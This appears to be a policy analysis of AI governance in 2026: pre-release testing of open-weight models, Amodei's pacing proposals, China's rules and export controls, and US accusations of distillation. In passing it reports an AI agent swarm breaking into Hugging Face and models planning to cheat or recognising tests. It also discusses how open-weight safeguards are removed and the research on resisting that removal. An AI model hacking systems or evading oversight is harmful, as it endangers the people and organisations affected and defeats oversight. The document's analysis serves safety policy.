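Amodei was answering the open letter published on Microsoft's website three days earlier. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the signatories had reason to fear restrictions after the government forced Claude Fable 5, a closed Anthropic model, offline in June.

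Amodei agrees with the signatories that open models increase competition and give customers more control, and that the government should deal with improper distillation through targeted rules, but he disagrees with them about safety.

| Question | Signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Does publishing weights make safeguards easier to develop? | Yes, because many outsiders can find weaknesses and repair them | Not necessarily, and the opposite is at least as likely |
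| Does wide access favour defenders? | Defenders need models comparable to the attackers' | It may favour attackers, especially in biology |
| What should justify restrictions? | "Real and demonstrated harms" | The results of tests before release |

In cybersecurity, each side has a real case to cite. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open-weight model when closed ones refused to help, which supports Microsoft and the other signatories. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview let chosen defenders find thousands of flaws before any comparable open model existed, which supports Amodei. Nobody has similar evidence for biology, where defenders can't release a fix overnight. The answer probably differs by field, which is a reason to test for each danger separately.

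The last disagreement is about who should bear the burden of proof. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense for a product that its maker can recall, but much less sense for published weights. However, test results can be wrong. An agency that relied on the Japanese institute's first, faulty score for GLM-5.3 would have approved the model.

Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. The State of AI, a trade site, points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft offers customers both kinds. DoorDash, one of the companies Congress asked about their use of Chinese models, also signed the letter.

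### From testing models to slowing them down

By September Amodei wanted companies not only to test their models but also to improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gives is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

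His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranks the possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He called for global testing in July, but he thinks testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder than such a ban. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

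Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but satellites can't show what a data centre is training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for advanced AI. According to a summary in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), government agencies or testers they license would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a model's training as well as its release. For open weights, an earlier check is attractive because a developer that has already paid for training will press hard to publish. On China, Amodei still wants both safety coordination and export controls, and he welcomes the incident channel.

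Anthropic has also slowed its own work a little. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated for cyber ability, six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the lead. Chinese developers might not gain all of that time, because those who distil American models would have to wait for the next one too.

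On the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own plan, under which laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Parekh notes that the plan specifies no government role or means of enforcement.

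A limit of this kind is least restrictive for whoever is furthest behind. A Chinese developer could sign and change nothing until it reached the limit, while the leading American developers waited there for it to catch up. China might therefore like the idea more than the United States would. Anyone can measure the perplexity of an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's help to measure a closed one properly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

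Both companies want governments in different countries to coordinate. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that this had to become "a top priority for governments around the world".

### What the United States does now

The United States already tests some models before release, but under rules that outsiders can't read. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic that month was compulsory, and OpenAI later limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was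 refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

A company therefore can't know in advance what result would lead the government to object. This uncertainty also weakens the American case abroad, because a negotiator who asked Beijing to adopt an equivalent system could not specify the standard it should meet.

Export controls can also come too late for open weights. The Commerce Department could get Anthropic's models offline because Anthropic ran them. The rules generally exempt published information, so an order against an American open-weight developer would have to come before the release.

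In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei calls the executive order an incremental step and asks for a system closer to how the United States approves aircraft. An independent tester would have to examine every model above a certain size, and the government could block or reverse its release. He wants safeguards against political favouritism and would limit the government's power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's requests for regulation have met a chilly response outside Anthropic.

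### What the duty would ask of a Chinese developer

Suppose China agreed to the same duty, and Z.ai wanted to publish the weights of a successor to GLM-5.3. The two governments would first need a threshold for deciding which models are capable enough to test.

Amodei's June plan uses the amount of computation in a model's training to decide whether it must be tested, and several laws use the same measure to decide which models they cover. California's law on advanced AI applies above 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes a serious risk above 10^25. A common estimate of the operations multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model from which it built DeepSeek-R1. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold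 and a thirtieth of the Californian one. A testing rule with either threshold would not have covered DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused the most alarm in Washington in early 2025. Kaplan writes that Anthropic, an American company, also trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the field, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A threshold based on ability would catch more of the models that need testing. For example, any model that matched Mythos Preview on a public hacking test might need the full examination. But someone has to run that first test honestly, and people can improve an open model after its release. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) reports that people have built more than 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. No agency could examine them all, so the test of an original model would have to cover what others could plausibly turn it into.

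The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that a government authorises. Z.ai would presumably want a Chinese one, and Americans would doubt its verdict. But once Z.ai published the model, CAISI could repeat the tests and might expose a false result within weeks. That would be too late to recall the model, but the United States could reject that tester's results in future. To check an American tester's approval of a closed Claude model, China would need inspectors or something like the secure enclaves that Trask and colleagues used. So an agreement on pre-release testing would be easier to verify for Chinese open models than for American closed ones.

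Who pays the tester also matters. AVERI, an American auditing organisation, took no money for an audit of Google DeepMind's work. Its founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested that at a larger scale companies could pay for audits but not choose the auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). That rule would help with Chinese testers too, since a laboratory that depends on Z.ai for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

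The developer of a closed model could respond to a failed test by tightening its filters, but Z.ai could not, so testers would have to judge its model after a serious attempt to remove the safeguards. OpenAI did something like this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was slightly better than existing open models. OpenAI cited these results when it decided to publish, though it had set the threshold and done the testing itself.

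If its model failed, Z.ai could keep selling it as a service, publish a weaker version, or retrain it without the dangerous material. It might also object that blocking the model would barely inconvenience an attacker, because an equally capable one was already available for download. By that reasoning, one careless release in any country lowers the standard everywhere, which supports Amodei's view that testing has to be global.

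Proving that the published weights are the ones that passed is comparatively easy. The tester runs the files through a standard formula to produce a short code, called a hash, which changes if even one number in the weights changes. If the tester publishes the hash, anyone who downloads the model can recalculate it and compare. Compressed versions have different hashes, so Z.ai would have to submit those versions as well. A match shows that users have the same model as the testers, but the tests may still have missed something.

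### Safeguards that might survive publication

People can undo a published model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so researchers have looked for ways to keep models from learning dangerous information in the first place.

In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, which added less than 1 percent to the computing required. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, and their other abilities did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 10,000 further training steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models whose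 safeguards were added after training.

Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05 percent of the original training data, so a government or a well-funded group could train on far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. That matters more for agents, which can search the web for what they don't know.

Filtering doesn't always work this well. Anthropic's researchers tried it in 2025 on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of such knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. It fell short partly because filters miss some dangerous documents, which then stay in the training data.

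Modular training is meant to handle this better. Amodei mentioned research on it by Anthropic and AE Studio, a software company, in his July statement. The developer reserves one part of the network for dangerous material, and training on documents labelled as dangerous mainly changes that part. The developer can later delete it and publish the rest, or keep the complete model for approved users such as vaccine researchers. Deleting that part may also remove some of what the model learned from dangerous documents that the filters missed, because the model tends to store related knowledge in the same place.

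Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge, and then deleted the part of the model reserved for biology. Restoring this knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model. This is encouraging, but DeepSeek-R1 is more than 2,600 times larger. Developers also would not want to release a model that knew no biology, so they would have to separate the dangerous parts from the rest far more precisely.

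Neither technique is likely to help much against cyberattacks. A model that can fix a flaw in a browser can also help someone exploit it. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of pathogens at little commercial cost, but it could hardly remove the programming ability that is largely why customers buy the model.

This makes the proposal more practical for biology than for cybersecurity. In biology, testers could estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to restore the missing ability, and a developer could pass by making that expensive enough. In cybersecurity, a strict test would block the release of the most capable open models, and developers would have no obvious way to make them acceptable. A more lenient test would allow the release of models like GLM-5.3, whose safeguards an attacker can cheaply remove.

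### Who would gain from the rule

Chinese commentators mostly see the proposal as an attempt by the leading companies to protect their position. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that the American companies want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argues that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits while newcomers struggle.

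Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which answers part of Liu's objection. The exemption doesn't help Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models are capable enough to need testing. A strict rule might force them to stop publishing their best weights and change their whole way of doing business, while Anthropic could go on selling access to its own models. The rule might be justified if open weights are more dangerous, but Amodei can hardly call it neutral.

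Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, objects for a different reason. He wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). A safety test can't resolve his objection, because a safe model can still give one company too much power.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) instead proposes requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. This would presumably slow the race by making new models less profitable, and no company could use safety rules to keep its own weights closed. But published weights can't be recalled, so every mistake would be permanent.

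American critics have similar suspicions. Dave Karpf, who has long studied the writings of technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is particularly doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires them and can impose fines. Karpf argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company.

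Karpf's criticism is strong against the voluntary arrangement Amodei announced in September, but weaker against the November plan, under which the law would require testing and evaluators, and a government could stop a model. He would still object to a company drafting its own regulations, and he could add that no such law exists yet.

Anthropic's conduct partly supports both views. It listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before the November essay. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) cites a group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. But a six-week delay is a big setback for a company in such a close race. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed a July petition for slower development, says he believes every signatory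 he knows is sincere. Even if Amodei's motives were purely commercial, the argument for testing open weights before release would be just as strong.

### Whether China would join, and keep its word

Many American critics object that only one side would obey. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who played down the September calls for a slowdown. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects China to sign an agreement and then break it, as the Soviet Union did with arms control. The Soviet Union did this in Amodei's preferred field, joining the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanding its secret programme.

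That example is a better argument against a speed limit than against testing open-weight models. A secret laboratory can hide a weapon and a government can hide a military model, but foreign testers can examine a model once a company publishes its weights. Testing public models would not stop the Chinese army from training its own. Amodei doesn't expect it to, so he relies on chip controls for that danger.

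The disadvantage of going first is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following closely for about ten years while catching up in chip production. If that is right, a few weeks of testing matter less than access to chips. Precautions would be a greater disadvantage if the lead were only four months or if delays accumulated. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the premise both sides share, arguing that Amodei asserts more than he shows about how a small lead in models would lead to military domination.

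Without China's participation, American testing would do some good by covering American models, but it would miss most of the leading open-weight ones. Amodei therefore needs China's agreement, but his way of asking for it has been poorly received. In his September essay, he calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and asks Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, report that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes an equally hostile response from the commerce ministry. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026),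 a policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after hearing such language.

The proposal's terms matter more than its wording. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries something in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, but Amodei would ask China to delay or withhold its best open models while still denying it chips. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead may give the United States more time for precautions, as in the race models, but it doesn't give a Chinese company a reason to submit to a test that its American competitors are more likely to pass.

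China has its own reasons to want some tests. The head of its security ministry has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, according to Castillo and Chan, and Chinese regulators already test models for other purposes. Its leaders might also accept rules from a body that the United States doesn't control. The Toda Peace Institute, which studies peace and disarmament, proposes a United Nations process to work out verification. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role, and a body that represents more than just democracies would certify models. The process could take years, and the United States might not accept the body's verdicts.

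Biology is the most promising place to begin. Both countries would suffer from an engineered epidemic, and a developer loses little by removing knowledge of pathogens from a model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to start addressing AI and biological weapons when they met in September. They could ask developers to have open-weight models tested for that one danger before publication, by a tester in the developer's own country, and to publish the hash of the files that passed. Neither country would have to show the other its test questions, and once the weights were public, each could check the other's results by running its own tests.

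## China's rules for its own open models

Amodei's proposal would require Chinese companies to test their open-weight models before publishing them. Chinese regulators already require tests before the public can use a chatbot, but these tests mostly cover what the chatbot tells people in China. Far fewer rules apply to model weights that anyone in the world can download.

### Services and weights

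The main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. A company or university that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public there is exempt. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Companies have registered more than 700 generative models, according to China Briefing, a publication for foreign businesses.

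A technical document from February 2024 sets out the tests. The provider needs at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set, which includes harmless questions about Chinese politics and history, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

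These tests would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a virus. The 2024 document mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves as long-term concerns, but sets no pass mark for either.

Suppose DeepSeek adds a new model to its Chinese app and publishes the weights on the same day. DeepSeek must register the service, label what the app generates as AI-made, and correct the model if it produces illegal content. If a Brazilian company downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for Brazilians, none of these duties apply to that chatbot. If a company in Shanghai uses the same weights in a chatbot for the Chinese public, it must meet the requirements for its own service. Other duties apply however DeepSeek releases the model. Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists data security and personal information laws among those in force, and these govern how a developer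 handles data in China.

The rules for services still have some effect on published weights. A developer that wants to offer a model in China trains it to avoid forbidden political answers, and the downloadable weights reflect that training. Users abroad can remove much of its effect with further training.

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with open models more directly. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024, and a revised version followed a year later. The revision warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can use published weights to train harmful models. It also covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. But the framework is only guidance, and it doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing a model.

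Binding rules on these dangers may take years. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added AI governance to the law but created no detailed duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that China's legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has written a model law that would require licences for high-risk AI activities. Its 2024 version would also reduce or remove liability for people who release AI openly and free of charge, if they follow national safety standards. A draft standard for classifying AI applications by security risk is open for comment until September 2027.

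### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with four observations about AI. In the first, according to the official summary (Chinese government, 2026), he called for openness and cooperation, including open source. In the second, he called for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI "secure and controllable".

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, disagrees with some foreign observers who concluded from Xi's phrase about open source that China would keep publishing weights whatever the danger. He traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan that predates large language models, and points out that Xi ended the speech by urging better measures against loss of control. A 2023 regulation on generative AI also commits the state to giving development and security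 equal weight. Webster thinks Beijing "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" between the two.

The Chinese government could have stopped companies from releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. That is probably right, though officials may have let some releases through without examining them closely.

He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds. Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor their posts, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a clampdown. Shortly before he wrote in August, British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at attacking software. GLM-5.3, which was much closer to them, came out within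 weeks, and Beijing did not stop that release either. Officials may tolerate more cyber risk than the earlier models posed, or they may not have had time to respond.

### Why companies publish

American export controls limit Chinese companies' supply of advanced chips, so they struggle to serve many customers while training the next model. Releasing the weights helps because customers who download them can run the model on their own chips. Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed start-ups how much attention an open release could attract from investors and potential staff, and that people who use Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services.

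The Chinese government also benefits from open models, which put Chinese technology into products around the world and may make the people who build on it think better of China. They also undercut the prices that American companies charge for closed models, which may appeal to officials who resent the chip controls. A policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. A speaker at the Shanghai conference promised that China would provide the world with high-performance open-source models, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

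These reasons could weaken even if safety concerns don't grow. Open models still earn only a small part of the industry's revenue, and a company with enough chips and customers may prefer to keep its best model closed.

### The proposal to control 23 technologies

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export and a longer list of technologies whose export it restricts. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) divides these 23 among large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

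The proposed bans include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. AI that helps people find software flaws would be restricted but not banned.

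Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews, describes the thresholds. A model's core technology would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank in the world's top ten.

The third condition would catch efficient models that the first two miss. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong considers it one of the top ten. A company can count its model's parameters, but it can't be sure where its model ranks unless officials say which ranking they use. Agent technology would be restricted if, for example, it coordinated at least 60 agents at once (the swarm that broke into Hugging Face had about 700) and met targets for speed and consistency.

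The ministry's treatment of a restricted technology depends on how it reaches foreigners. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, which Xinhua published.

| How the technology goes abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not controlled as a technology export |
| It runs in a light version on the user's own device | Not controlled as a technology export |
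| It is already public | Not controlled |
| A company publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company runs it on its own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence may be available |
| A company installs it locally abroad in other cases | Controlled |

With an automatic licence, the company still has to declare the export, but approval should follow almost immediately. The proposal counts the first publication of a restricted model as an export, but the controls would not cover copies that are already public.

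The public could comment until 15 November. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect. They decide for themselves whether a technology is covered. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing. The temporary rules therefore already applied to open publication in practice, and two leading companies had complied with them in under a week.

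### What the proposal is for

The ministry gives safety as one aim. Its spokesperson warned of the harm that non-state actors or malicious organisations could do with technologies suited to attacking sensitive systems, and said that China wanted to ensure AI "always remains under human control" (in translation). In the fuller statement that CCTV News published, the ministry added that the measures did not target any particular country and that other major economies also had export controls.

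The registration requirements suggest a stronger interest in who acquires Chinese technology. The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. A public release has no single recipient and often no price. Officials can't tell from this information whether a model can help someone make a weapon, so registration can't replace the tests Amodei wants.

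Rong connects the proposal with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. A research institute at Fudan University called this way of leaving China "bath-style" overseas expansion, because the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origins. Under the October announcement, companies must register a sale of listed technology, or a foreign takeover of the company that owns it, before completing the deal.

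For open weights, the ministries chose something close to the lightest option they had considered. Since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials had discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says these talks included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and covered unreleased models.

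The ban on malicious code could still become a serious restriction. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software by itself. Z.ai could publish a successor if officials applied the ban only to purpose-built hacking tools, but if they applied it to any model that writes working attacks, it might cover all of the most capable open models. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, which suggests the narrower reading, but the ban would give it a legal basis for restricting these models if it changed its mind.

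### China's plan for cooperation

China has long argued that a wide group of countries should set AI rules and that poorer ones should get help. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, as CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) reported. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Henan government's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. In his speech, Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country.

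Xi repeated the call for cooperation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific business leaders in Shenzhen in November (Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). China also negotiates directly with the United States, but a larger organisation gives it more influence over the agenda and lets it offer other countries models they can run themselves. The October proposal promises easier export terms for members of the new organisation when they share technology, train people or write rules together.

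Chinese commentators contrast this with American policy. Yuyuan Tantian says the United States assumes that technology is safe only "in the hands of a few people", and argues that Washington wants to keep its lead because whoever has the most advanced AI has an advantage in making the rules. It criticises Amodei for proposing that democracies form a bloc to control the supply of AI technology. Complaints about American restrictions are widespread. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance.

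The accusation is partly true, since Amodei asks for safety cooperation and chip controls in the same essay. But China's own proposal resembles a rule the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while exempting published weights. China now proposes the same computing threshold and a similar exemption. Yuyuan Tantian criticises the American rule for treating countries differently according to their relations with Washington, but China would also give better terms to members of an organisation it founded. Both governments cite security and want to protect their industries, but the commercial motive doesn't by itself show that either has invented the danger.

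### Whether developers hold weights back

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks over safety, the clearest case of a Chinese company doing so, though the delay did little to prevent misuse once the weights were out. China's state-run Global Times later presented delayed release as one way Chinese companies were improving security, which suggests that officials at least don't object to the practice.

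Other gaps are harder to interpret. Moonshot also offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing the weights, but a company may do this to attract paying customers first. Baidu keeps ERNIE 5.0 closed, possibly for purely commercial reasons. A company could also cancel a release for safety reasons without telling anyone, and Chinese developers publish so few safety results that outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

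The evidence therefore supports only the claim that one leading developer briefly delayed a capable model and then released it. It would be more impressive if a company said a model had failed a test and that it would keep the weights closed until it fixed the problem, especially if a competitor was about to publish a similar model.

### What Beijing would gain from sharing test results

Suppose Chinese testers find that an unreleased DeepSeek model can break into a type of server used by banks in both China and the United States, and only the American company that makes the software can properly fix the flaw. If Beijing warned Washington before the weights were released, the company could fix the flaw sooner, protecting Chinese banks as well as American ones.

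If DeepSeek publishes the model, the warning would deprive Beijing of only a few weeks of secrecy, because CAISI can test the model anyway. Beijing would give up more by warning about a model that DeepSeek meant to keep closed, because the Americans might otherwise never learn what it could do. Chinese officials would also worry that Washington would use a bad result against Chinese companies, as the American commerce secretary did with CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

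Beijing would gain most from test results on closed American models, which Chinese testers can't examine as thoroughly as Americans can examine Chinese models with published weights. Because Americans can already test these open models themselves, Washington has little reason to trade its own results for more information about them. Beijing could still offer results on unreleased models, or on how models behave in Chinese, where American testers have less experience.

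In China, Yuyuan Tantian has already made an argument that supports sharing safety information. It argues that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so more research institutes and governments can check for dangers and reproduce each other's findings. Yuyuan Tantian was arguing that the leading companies shouldn't be the only judges of risk, but the same reasoning applies equally well to two governments comparing results on the same open model.

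The October proposal could make some of this exchange harder. A test score is unlikely to count as a technology export, but a tool that uses AI to find software flaws might. Testers often need such a tool to repeat a result. The ministry plans automatic licences for work on international standards and for joint research that uses foreign resources. If it extended these licences to safety testing, Chinese testers could send American testers the method along with the score.

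## American restrictions on Chinese labs and models

While American and Chinese officials were agreeing to warn each other about AI accidents, the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models, announced new limits on China's access to chips, and considered how to discourage American businesses from using Chinese models. These measures are mainly about competition, but they also affect what safety information the two countries can share.

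### The accusation of distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

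The agencies accept that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a legitimate technique, but they object to how these companies got access to the American models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to China, so the Chinese developers went through resellers called "transfer stations", which help hide where requests come from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. When an American company blocked one route, the developers' software switched to another.

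According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. American companies had published some figures in February. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users.

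Some of the dates in the agencies' evidence are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have used these two for later updates, and the accusation could be true even if a date is wrong. But the inconsistency gives Chinese officials something to dispute, and outsiders can't check the rest of the evidence without the American companies' logs or the Chinese companies' training data.

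China denied the charge the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called for more cooperation on AI, while her ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the incident channel later that month, had said the Chinese could "never get ahead" of the United States by distilling its models. Even if he is right, distillation matters for safety because it shortens the time defenders have before an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. The distilled model may also lack the original's safeguards. For example, a developer who collects only answers to programming questions gets the programming ability without the training to refuse dangerous requests.

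The accusation gives American developers a reason to show less of how their models behave. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or has recognized a test. This reasoning is also excellent material for distillation because it shows how to reach an answer, and the agencies say Chinese companies have tried to extract it. An American company that published thousands of full transcripts to document its model's misbehaviour might be giving its competitors training data. Test scores and incident reports contain far too little text for that, so distillation is not a good reason to withhold them.

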